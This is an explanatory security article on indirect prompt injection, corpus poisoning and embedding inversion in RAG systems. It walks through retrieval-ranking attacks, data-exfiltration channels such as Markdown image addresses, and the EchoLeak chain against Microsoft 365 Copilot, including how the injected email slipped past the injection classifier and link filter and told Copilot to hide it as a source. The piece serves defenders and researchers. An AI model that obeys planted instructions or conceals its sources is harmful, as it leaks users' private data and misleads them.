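# Threat models for retrieval stores, embedding stores and prompt-completion logs: indirect prompt injection and embedding inversion

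## The three stores and the two attacks

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building applications on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A RAG system searches stored text for passages relevant to a question and copies them into the prompt, the text the model works from when it answers. Companies like the design because it gives the model access to internal documents that were not in its training data, and because editing a document costs far less than retraining a model.

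Such a system stores three kinds of data. The retrieval store holds the text passages that the system searches and copies into prompts. The embedding store holds embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, also called vectors. An embedding model computes them from the passages so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The prompt-completion log records the prompts sent to the model and its responses.

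Two attacks are relevant to these stores. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model later reads on someone else's behalf, and the model follows them. In embedding inversion, an attacker who has obtained embeddings reconstructs the original text from the numbers. Both attacks are now well known. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes security checklists, ranked prompt injection first among its ten risks for language-model applications in 2026 and kept an entry for vector and embedding weaknesses, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

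### One document's path

The example here is an invented company that sells accounting software and runs a support assistant. Customers write in through a public ticket form that anyone can fill in. Staff keep an internal wiki of procedures. The assistant searches the wiki and old tickets, looks up the customer's account, and emails a reply, which staff sometimes check first. The company rents a hosted vector database (a database built for searching embeddings) from one supplier. It sends its logs to a separate tracing vendor, whose dashboard the engineers use to find out why an answer went wrong.

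One example is a wiki page on refunds that the head of support wrote and only support and finance staff may open. It lists the largest refund staff can grant without asking and the name of the manager who approves anything bigger.

Ingestion begins when a program collects the page from the wiki, using a service account that can read every page. A parser then strips the layout and keeps the words, sometimes including words that no person would see. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a résumé with white text on a white background, which a screening system takes in along with the rest. Next, the system cuts the page into chunks, passages of a few hundred words or fewer, and the embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. The chunk's text goes into the retrieval store. Its vector goes into the embedding store, with an identifier and some metadata such as the source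 and the date. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the offline indexing phase, which comes before the online phase that begins with a query.

Now a customer writes that the company has charged her twice and she wants her money back. The system runs her question *q* through the same embedding model *E* and compares the result with the stored vectors. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

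sim(*q*, *c*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*c*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*c*)‖)

where *c* is a chunk. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The system takes the *k* chunks with the highest scores, for some small *k*, and the refund chunk is among them even though the customer never used the word "refund". Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the rest compactly. The retriever picks a set of documents *D_q* out of the knowledge base, the system combines them with the question into an augmented query *q′* = (*q*, *D_q*), and the model *G* produces the answer *y* = *G*(*q′*). The model therefore receives the customer's question and the company's wiki text in a single input, usually below some standing instructions from the developer.

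The pipeline of Arzanipour and colleagues ends when the user gets the answer, but working systems generally also write a log. In the example, the assistant sends the tracing vendor a trace, which is a structured record of every step it took to serve the request. The trace includes the full prompt with the refund chunk inside it, the account details the assistant looked up, and the reply. If forty customers request refunds that week, the log may gain forty copies of the chunk.

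Logging this much is useful for debugging, and security people ask for it too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises teams to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output.

So one wiki page has become three further sets of data, held by two outside suppliers. These don't have to be in three separate products. Many vector databases let a developer store the chunk's text in the same record as its vector, which saves a second lookup. A RAG diagram from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, shows document text flowing into the model's context from a resource labelled "vector db", which makes sense only if the database returns text or a pointer to it. "Vector database" on an architecture drawing can therefore mean vectors alone or vectors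 stored with their text. The two arrangements fail differently, so a reviewer should find out which one the system uses.

### The two attacks

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection. The attacker, who has no access to the model, puts instructions into data that the application is likely to fetch, such as a web page, an email or a file in a document collection, and waits for a user's question to bring the data in. According to NIST, the attack depends on being able to modify outside sources of information that will enter the model's context. It works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, when the CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. In the invented company,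 the equivalent is a ticket containing a sentence addressed to the assistant rather than the staff. Planting a false fact, such as a wrong refund limit, is a different attack because it corrupts the answer without changing the model's task.

In embedding inversion, an attacker who holds a vector *v* = *E*(*x*) tries to recover the text *x*, or something close enough to be useful. Embedding is not encryption, so no key protects the text. An embedding must preserve meaning for search to work, and an attacker may be able to recover what it preserves, typically by training a second model to turn vectors into text. *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, an entry in a risk catalogue from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, cites the paper *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* as evidence that such recovery can reach high fidelity. FINOS also describes a weaker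 attack, membership inference, in which the attacker embeds a guess such as "Company A to acquire Company B" and probes the store for signs that the subject is there. Unlike inversion, which can reveal text the attacker would not have guessed, membership inference only tests a guess the attacker already has.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database* (2026) groups inversion with attacks that need prior knowledge of user queries or of the embedding model *E*. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, reports that attackers can do without the model's internal weights, and describes one method that trains a stand-in to imitate a model the attacker cannot query. The two accounts are compatible if "knowledge" can mean just a fair idea of how the model behaves. Keeping the embedding model secret may therefore give a defender little protection against inversion.

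To change a model's behavior through injection, an attacker must be able to get text into a store. Inversion threatens confidentiality instead, and requires getting vectors out. Restricting read access to a store therefore doesn't prevent injection through a public form that writes to it.

### What goes into a threat model

A threat model lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and what obstacles they would face. For these stores it has five parts: the asset, the adversary, the adversary's access, the adversary's goal, and the trust boundaries the attack crosses.

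An asset is anything whose exposure or alteration would cause harm. Listing "the database" as a single asset is too coarse. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) treats a dataset's raw data, embeddings and metadata as separate assets, and classes the passages that a RAG system retrieves as part of the model's input. The refund page is therefore several assets: its text, its vectors, the record of who may read it, and the part of the prompt it occupies when retrieved.

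Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by their access to the model and by whether they already know some of the training data or stored documents. A black-box adversary can only send queries and read answers, while a white-box adversary can see some or all of the model's internals, which they take to include document embeddings. This gives four types, ranging from an "unaware observer", who has black-box access and no knowledge of the data, to an "aware insider", who has white-box access and some knowledge of the data. The scheme is useful for questions about leakage, but it doesn't cover whether the adversary can add a document, which matters most for injection. A stranger with access to the ticket form is an unaware observer, the weakest type, but can still write into the retrieval store.

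Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have a finer scale that also covers writing. For reading, it runs from inspecting a whole asset, through inspecting part of it or inferring its properties indirectly, to observing how often the system uses it. For writing, it distinguishes making arbitrary changes to an asset from contributing to it or influencing it. They point out that power over a component usually gives a weaker power over the whole. Someone who files a ticket controls every word of it, but only contributes to the prompt that includes it. In prompt injection, contributing to the prompt is enough for the attack to work. Inversion lets someone who can inspect the vectors inspect at least part of the text.

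Attackers' goals fit fairly well into the four categories NIST uses: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong or attacker-chosen results, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on what the model will output. One planted ticket could serve any of these goals, so a defender cannot infer the goal from the method, and a threat model needs to list the goal separately.

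A trust boundary is a place where data passes between parties with different rights. The support assistant has an obvious one at the ticket form and less obvious ones where vectors go to the database supplier and traces go to the tracing vendor. Queries cross boundaries too. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) considers an adversary who tampers with a user's question on its way to the model, and notes that deployments route queries through gateways and logging or analytics services, any of which might be compromised. A boundary would be most useful inside the prompt, but current models do not enforce a security boundary between the instructions and the data there, according to David C's post.

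*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) gives a compact example of a threat model for injection through retrieval. The attacker wants the system to carry out instructions the attacker has chosen. The attacker can send text to the embedding model through its public interface and get vectors back, but cannot see the model's parameters. A defender can check assumptions like these against a real system in a few minutes. For example, if the assistant uses a commercial embedding model that is open to the public, anyone can buy the access this attacker has.

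### Why these stores are unusual

Companies have kept hostile text in databases for decades without much trouble. A customer can type a database command into a ticket form, and the database will never run it if the developers have used parameterised queries, the standard defence. The risk changes when a model with access to customer accounts reads the ticket, because text written by one person can then steer a program that acts for someone else, with that person's permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges, and David C argues that language models are inherently confusable deputies. Cross-site scripting is a similar problem, in which one visitor leaves code on a web page and another visitor's browser runs it. The fix for both database commands and cross-site scripting was to enforce a separation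 between code and data. David C doubts that any equivalent will ever fully work for a model, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

The other unusual property is that a copy doesn't automatically follow the original's access rules or get deleted with it. The wiki controls who may read the refund page. The service account had permission to collect the page, but nothing downstream checks readers' permission unless somebody builds that in. OWASP gives the example of several tenants (customers or user groups that share one system) whose data sits in the same vector database, so that one group's question can retrieve another group's material. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), which summarises a data-security guide from OWASP (2026), warns that an embedding can remain after the customer record behind it is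 deleted, because nobody listed the embedding for erasure. It adds that logging systems often have weaker access controls than the systems they monitor.

Backups and search indexes have always created stray copies of documents, but everyone recognises a backup as a copy. An embedding is a list of, say, a thousand decimal numbers and looks like the output of a calculation, so an engineer can send it to a supplier in good faith without thinking that he has sent the document.

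### Which attack applies to which store

| Store | Indirect prompt injection | Embedding inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Possible wherever an outsider's text reaches ingestion; takes effect when the chunk enters a prompt. | Pointless: whoever can read the store already has the text. |
| Embedding store | A bare vector carries no instructions; the attack needs the text beside it. | Possible for anyone who can read the vectors and use or imitate the embedding model. |
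| Prompt-completion log | Possible only where a model later reads the log. | Matters only where the log has itself been embedded; the entries are already plain text. |

A RAG system of this kind uses vectors to choose which chunks of text to give the model, which never receives the vectors themselves. An attacker who can alter the vectors can make the system retrieve the wrong chunks and so degrade its answers, but cannot add text that way. People often speak of injecting a prompt into a vector database, which obscures this limit. If the database also stores the text, it is also a retrieval store, and the first row of the table applies to it.

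A thief who copies a database that contains text doesn't need inversion, because he can read the text directly. Inversion matters most to a company that, as a precaution, kept its text on its own systems and gave the supplier only vectors.

Whether either attack matters for prompt-completion logs depends on how the logs are later used. Logs store plain text, so a thief can read them without inverting anything. Inversion becomes relevant when engineers embed past conversations to make them searchable or to build a semantic cache, which returns an old answer when a new question has a similar embedding. Those embeddings may then be copied to more places than the log itself. Injection becomes relevant when a model reads the log to summarise it, grade the answers or remember an earlier conversation. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT's plugins could save a conversation to memory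 along with the documents retrieved during it, and that those documents might contain injections.

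## How planted text comes to be retrieved

A planted instruction has no effect until the system retrieves it. The text must first get through ingestion, and the system must then select it from everything in the store for a question a user actually asks. Much of the early work on indirect prompt injection skipped this step. Researchers placed the hostile text directly in the model's context, or had the test user ask about the "latest email" when that was the planted one, a shortcut that *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* criticises.

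### Ways into the store

The invented company's ticket form lets outsiders add text to the store, and most companies have several such routes. An assistant that searches a mailbox takes in text from anyone who knows the address. If it crawls the web, it takes in whatever a site's owner publishes. Shared documents and synced wikis admit text from everyone with editing rights, and because a service account collects the pages automatically, a change can reach the store within hours without anyone approving it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also lists fake news stories, Wikipedia edits, and insiders who can write to a private knowledge base. It cites a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Someone with write access to the vector database could also insert records directly, which is a problem of database permissions.

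Parsing can make planted text harder to notice. Once a parser has extracted hidden words, such as the white-on-white text in OWASP's résumé example, the chunk doesn't distinguish them from the visible ones, and the embedding model computes one vector from both. A member of staff who opens the original sees nothing odd. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions PhantomText, a toolkit that hides text at this document-loading stage. A parser that reads a picture of the page would miss white-on-white text but would make more reading errors.

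### Ranking among the top k

Once the planted passage is in the store, the retriever ranks it against the genuine ones by their cosine similarity to the query. Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how it can rank above them.

Suppose the customer's question about being charged twice has the vector (4, 3) and the refund chunk has the vector (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5. Their cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths, which gives (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. Now suppose someone files a ticket whose vector is (1, 1).

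| Passage | Vector | Cosine with (4, 3) | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on duplicate invoices | (12, 5) | 0.97 | 1 | 2 |
| Wiki page on refunds | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 2 | 3 |
| Wiki page on closing an account | (5, 12) | 0.86 | 3 | 4 |
| Planted ticket | (1, 1) | 0.99 | none | 1 |

If *k* is 2, the system used to give the model the pages on duplicate invoices and refunds. The planted ticket now replaces the refunds page, so the model no longer receives the refund limit that the assistant needed.

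In general, a planted passage *p* reaches the prompt when

sim(*q*, *p*) > *s*ₖ(*q*)

where *s*ₖ(*q*) is the score of the *k*-th best genuine passage for that question. In the example, *s*₂ is 0.96. The company could add a million pages about printers and public holidays without making the attack any harder, because none of them would score above 0.96 on a question about double charges.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* calls this threshold the corpus competition level and measures it. On NFCorpus, a biomedical collection, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.64 on average, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million web passages, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A support assistant is therefore easiest to attack on questions its own documentation covers poorly. Collection size showed no visible relation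 to the attack's success.

### The two parts of a planted item

An instruction aimed at a model doesn't look much like a customer's question, so similarity search tends not to retrieve it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested this by planting a bare instruction in 11 public document collections, and the system never retrieved it for a natural question. An attacker can get around this by building the planted text from two parts, which the paper calls the trigger fragment, written only to get the text retrieved, and the attack fragment, which contains the instruction.

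Zou and colleagues arrived at the same split by setting out two conditions for a successful item. It must rank among the top *k* (the retrieval condition), and once in the prompt it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Their comparison attacks each met only one condition. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, planting only copies of the question filled every retrieved place but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. A text optimised to sway the model, without regard to the question's vector, was never retrieved, and the attacker's answer appeared 2% of the time.

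The embedding model computes one vector for the whole chunk, so the trigger has to move that vector closer to the question while the instruction moves it further away. In one test in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, adding a trigger raised an item's similarity to the question from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. Triggers optimised for one instruction also raised the similarity of others, so if a defender blocks one instruction, an attacker could reuse the same trigger with another. Searching for the trigger is difficult because its words can be ordinary. On a collection of financial questions, the most common one was "business".

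### One planted passage per question

The attacker in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* can query the embedding model and add one item to the store. The attacker knows the target question but not what else the store contains. An automated search proposes many short triggers, scores each by how close the complete item's embedding is to the question's, and then tries more triggers like those that scored best. This takes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model per question. The search cost $0.21 with small commercial models from OpenAI or Voyage AI.

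The tests used 100 questions from each of the 11 collections, which ranged over news, finance, medicine and fact-checking. An attack counted as a success if the planted item was among the five documents retrieved. On seven collections, triggers of five to ten tokens succeeded almost every time. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, and the success rate typically passed 80% only with triggers of about 15 tokens. The abstract's claim of near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks is slightly overstated, but the result is still strong for a single item among millions. Larger and commercial embedding models were no safer than small open ones when the attacker optimised against the model the system used.

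A further test used the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's mail. The software agents in this test, which choose their own steps and tools, often reworded the user's question before searching. In one task with GPT-4o, a planted email that repeated the user's question reached the top five search results in 56% of cases. An email with an optimised trigger ranked that high every time.

The attack depends heavily on knowing which embedding model the system uses. A trigger built on a small Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while triggers built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Hiding the choice of embedding model may therefore protect more against this attack than against inversion, although an attacker can guess the model, and can guess many times if the form accepts many tickets.

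### Planting a false fact

Zou and colleagues studied an attacker who plants a short, fluent passage stating something false, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, rather than an instruction. The model repeats the claim because the passage appears to answer the question. Their simpler attacker can't read the store or query the retriever or the model. This attacker puts the target question in front of the false passage, reasoning that no other text would be more similar to the question.

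They planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the system retrieved five passages per question. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model:

| Source of the questions | Genuine texts in the store | Retrieved places taken by planted texts | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
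| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |

The attack also worked on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, where it succeeded for at least 94% of the questions. The answering models tested are now old, and a current one might be less likely to repeat a surprising claim. But a better answering model wouldn't change the share of retrieved passages that were planted, because that depends on the embedding model.

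These numbers come from conditions that favor the attacker: the attacker knows the exact question, the questions have short factual answers, and five planted texts compete for five places, so the model often reads nothing genuine. When fewer of the five retrieved passages were planted, the success rate dropped. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Five planted texts can meet that condition even among 50 retrieved passages, because most of the genuine ones probably don't contain the answer. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Later attacks need fewer texts. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues report successful poisoning with a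 single document.

A threat model should list false facts separately from planted instructions, because they succeed under different conditions. A false refund limit is easy to retrieve for questions about refunds because it is already on that subject. Even without the question prepended, the false passages took 48% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions and 99% on HotpotQA, whereas a bare instruction was not retrieved in the other paper's tests. The model must then favor the false fact over any genuine passages retrieved with it, and the damage is mostly limited to answers on that subject. A planted instruction is harder to get retrieved, but one copy in the prompt may be enough, and an attacker can use it to request actions unrelated to refunds.

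Zou and colleagues compared planted false facts with planted instructions that contained the target question and told the model what to answer. The instructions succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS MARCO, less often than the false facts on all three. Much of the gap on Natural Questions and MS MARCO probably comes from retrieval, because the instructions made up only about three quarters of the retrieved passages there.

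### Hybrid search and reranking

Both main results come from systems that search by embeddings alone. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the mainstream design now combines embeddings with keyword search, then uses a second model to reorder the candidates. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* lists both features as untested and notes that they might weaken its attack.

Keyword search usually means BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the question words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid search merges the BM25 ranking with the embedding ranking. In *Semantic Chameleon*'s experiments (2026), a simple hybrid blocked every attack whose text came from gradient-guided optimisation, in which the attacker uses the embedding model's internals to choose words. This is probably because such words can move a passage's vector toward the question's vector without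 appearing in the question, in which case they add nothing to the passage's BM25 score.

A planted text that copies the question can be retrieved by both halves of a hybrid system. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted texts containing the full question followed by an injected instruction. One planted text per question reached the top ten results for all 300 questions on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and for 89% of questions on NFCorpus. With five planted texts, the share of SciFact questions with any genuine evidence in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%.

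The collections were small, at 5,183 and 3,633 documents, and the hybrid used an older technique called latent semantic analysis instead of a modern embedding model. The researchers also tested a modern model, BGE-small, but without keyword search, and five planted texts reached the top ten for at least 98.8% of questions. So hybrid search seems to stop odd-looking optimised text but let plain repetition through. It is an open question whether it stops an item that contains both a copied question and an optimised trigger. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* built such items but tested them only on embedding search.

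Reranking looks like a better obstacle. A reranker reads the question and a candidate passage together, which is too slow for a whole store but fast enough for a few dozen candidates. It favours passages that make sense on their own and answer the question. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many existing attacks weaken substantially after reranking. They also found that chunking breaks planted documents apart. They measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives in its best chunk. At their smallest chunk size, the median for the PoisonedRAG attack was 0.32, but a chunk needed about 0.70 to get through reranking reliably.

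An attacker can adapt to this too. Nie and colleagues wrote planted text so that every chunk makes sense alone, and the median rose to 0.81, with only 7% of documents below the threshold. This attacker needs a stand-in reranker similar to the real one, or at least the ability to query the real one's scores. The loss from chunking probably also depends on the length of the planted text. Zou and colleagues' false passages are about 30 words plus the question, which would usually fit inside one chunk of a few hundred words.

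Zou and colleagues tested their attack against Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that judge whether retrieved passages are relevant or useful before relying on them. A relevance check is a poor filter for text that an attacker wrote to be relevant, and the attack still succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions.

### Questions the attacker has to guess

Every experiment above gives the attacker the question in advance. Few real attackers have its exact wording, but they may not need it. Sung and colleagues took the 162 SciFact questions with at least eight meaningful words and planted five texts containing only some of those words, chosen at random. With two words, about a fifth of the question, a planted text reached the hybrid system's top ten for 39.5% of questions. With four words, the figure rose to 89.5%.

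Rewording the question also makes the attack modestly less successful. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question before the search, their success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. It fell further, to between 52% and 72%, when the system was an agent that wrote its own search phrases, although some of that drop may be because the agent worked through several steps.

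The invented company's attacker could easily guess what customers will ask. Customers of accounting software ask about refunds, double charges and lost passwords, and the company's own help pages list the common questions. The same planted text would rarely be retrieved for other questions. In Zou and colleagues' tests, planted texts were retrieved for only 0.3% of the questions they weren't written for.

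Some newer attacks target a whole subject rather than a known question. Xu and colleagues describe GASLITE, which optimises text to rank for unseen questions about a chosen concept and needs access to the embedding model's internals. MIRAGE doesn't need that access, and generates likely questions by simulating the people who would ask them. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 pursue broad targets, though some of these aim to extract data rather than plant it. Only two of the 56 defence papers address broad targets. A defence that reports good results against attacks on known questions may do much worse against these broader attacks.

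### Defences and their measured effect

The defences that need the fewest resources act at search time or filter the store for suspicious text. One filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and relies on planted text reading like gibberish.

| Defence | False facts, five planted per question (Zou and colleagues) | Instructions, one planted per question (*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*) |
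|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question before searching | Success down by 6 to 12 percentage points | Retrieval down by less than 10% on most collections; fully restored when the attacker prepared for several phrasings |
| Filter by perplexity | Catching most planted texts also flagged a large share of genuine ones | Worked at first; a simple change to the planted text defeated it |
| Remove exact duplicates | No effect, as each planted text was worded differently | No test |
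| Retrieve 50 passages instead of 5 | Success down from 99% to 41% on HotpotQA | No test |
| Mask random words in stored text | No test | Negligible effect |

Retrieving more passages is the most effective entry in the table, but it could make planted instructions a greater threat. A larger *k* lowers *s*ₖ, the score that a planted passage has to beat. Genuine passages can outweigh a false fact, but an instruction may be just as effective when more text surrounds it.

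Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects any passage containing too many of the question's words. When set to reject near-complete copies, the rule removed every text that repeated the full question, which they say is unsurprising because it fits the attack exactly. Stricter settings can sharply reduce the quality of ordinary search, since good answers also repeat the question's words. Reordering results for diversity left the share of affected questions unchanged, even though the five planted texts were nearly identical.

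Defences at ingestion ought to do better, because they can use facts about a document that its author can't change so easily. Recording provenance means storing with each chunk who wrote it, when, and how it arrived. With that record, the assistant can answer questions about refund limits only from the staff wiki, and engineers who discover one planted ticket can delete everything else from the same account. Provenance doesn't protect against an insider or an attacker who has taken over a trusted account.

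A per-source limit, which caps how many retrieved passages may come from one outside author, would weaken an attack that needs five texts to fill five places. It would not stop a single planted instruction, and it would do little against false facts if anyone can file tickets under five names. Scanning for commands at ingestion would help against planted instructions, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught them with few false alarms. However, scanning would miss a false refund limit because it contains no command.

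There is little evidence on how well ingestion controls work. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers whose attack begins with planting material in the store, but only four whose main defence protects the store itself. Experts selected the 135 papers in the review from 552 eligible ones, so the ratio is rough, but the difference is large enough to suggest that defences for the store need more research. Xu and colleagues also observe that planted text is becoming more fluent and more like the documents around it, which makes any filter that looks for anomalies less effective.

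The invented company's safest choice is probably to let the assistant search only the asking customer's own tickets. A planted ticket could then be retrieved only for questions from the account that filed it. The assistant could no longer use other customers' solved problems unless staff rewrote the useful ones as wiki pages. An assistant that searches a mailbox can't be restricted this way, because it has to read messages from strangers.

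## How retrieved text takes control of the model and data gets out

The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved chunks as a single sequence of tokens, *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ. From that sequence it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

The application picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Every earlier token can affect the result, and the model's formula has no term for who wrote each one.

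Chat applications put markers around the developer's text, the user's text and often the retrieved text, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model tend to treat text after some markers as more authoritative than text after others, and nothing enforces that tendency.

Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023 and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

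Training models never to follow instructions in retrieved text would be impractical, because companies want them to follow some of those instructions. The invented company's refund page might direct staff to check the invoice date, apologise, and then offer the money back, and an assistant that ignored this would be useless. The model therefore has to identify which retrieved instructions belong to the task, so an attacker can take control by writing one that seems to belong.

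NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes an application that answers questions about people's favourite books, using entries that users type into a web form. Instead of a title, one user enters a claim that all other information is out of date and that everyone's favourite is *The Divine Comedy*. The search retrieves this entry along with the genuine one, and the application gives the attacker's answer. The injection affects everyone whose question retrieves it, whereas one typed into the attacker's own chat usually affects only the attacker's reply.

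### What else the attacker needs

A model that follows a planted instruction does little harm if it has nothing worth stealing and no means of acting. Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about many of these attacks, calls the combination that enables data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. For other harms, the attacker may need only a tool. If the support assistant could issue refunds, an attacker could use a planted ticket to request one without any data leaving the company.

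If the assistant retrieves the attacker's ticket while answering another customer's question, the prompt also contains that customer's account details. The reply goes to the customer, so the attacker needs another way to get the data out, such as an email tool that lets the model choose the recipient. If the attacker asks the question himself, he can get data through the reply. He then gets only what the system puts into his own prompt, but in this company that can include the staff-only refund page.

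The chance that a planted item leads to a leak is the product of the chances at each step:

P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(valuable data in reach and a channel open, if followed)

Developers have limited control over the middle factor, and even a low value can produce a high risk over many attempts. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a study by Khodayari and colleagues of instructions planted on the web, which found that models complied up to 8% of the time. If thirty customers' questions retrieve a ticket with that success rate, the chance that the model follows its instructions at least once is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, since the same text goes to the same model each time, but the customers' questions differ and the attacker can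 also vary the text. The last factor depends mostly on the system's design, and developers can sometimes reduce it to zero.

### Ways out for the data

Most assistants write their replies in Markdown, a notation that turns plain text into headings, links and images. Markdown specifies an image by its web address, and the user's browser requests the picture from that address as soon as the reply appears. An attacker exploits this by having the model write an image address on the attacker's server with the stolen data added to the end. The server records the request, including the data, even if it never returns a picture. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click on it.

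Some assistants can open web pages with a tool. These requests come from the provider's servers, so restrictions in the user's browser don't apply to them. Data can also leave without a request to any outside site if the assistant writes it into a record that the attacker can open. The Hacker News quotes the security company Praetorian as warning that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to is a potential exfiltration channel.

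| Channel | What sends the data | Does the user have to click? | A control that narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a reply | The user's browser | Yes | Remove links to outside sites |
| Image in a reply | The user's browser | No | Load images only from listed hosts |
| Tool that opens web pages | The provider's server | No | Refuse addresses that the model composed |
| Outgoing email | The mail system | No | Let program code set the recipient |
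| Shared record | The assistant's own write | No | Ask the user first, and keep new records private |

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes an attack that his team at Aim Labs built on that fact. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. She only has to ask Copilot an ordinary question that causes it to retrieve the email. The attack had to get past a series of obstacles:

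1. **The injection detector.** Microsoft runs classifiers that are supposed to stop injected instructions before they reach the model. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifiers let it through.
2. **Retrieval.** The email was long, and its sections opened with different office topics, such as leave of absence. Once the system had cut it into chunks, it matched questions on many subjects.
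3. **The model.** The instructions asked for the most sensitive information in the model's context and directed the model to put it into a web address.
4. **The link filter.** Copilot removed outside links written in the usual Markdown notation but missed a less common one. Images in the less common notation got through as well.
5. **The browser.** Copilot's web page allowed images only from a list of hosts, which did not include the attacker's server. It did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

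The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files. An earlier version used a SharePoint address instead of Teams, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

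Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, according to Willison. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to take any action.

Ravia calls the central weakness an "LLM scope violation": text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. He argues that detecting such an email is inherently difficult because its instructions could easily be meant for a colleague. Aim was promoting its own guardrails, so his claim that existing products fail to stop the technique deserves some caution. But he describes the attack chain in detail, and Microsoft patched the flaw.

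The underlying weakness remained after EchoLeak was fixed. In December 2026 the same team, by then part of the network-security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click chains against Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each began with an email containing instructions that looked like legitimate requests, and Microsoft's injection detector again failed to stop them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three different ways the data got out. In one, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing sent that information to the attacker's server when it fetched the address. Bing was already on the list of permitted image hosts that Ravia had published in 2025.

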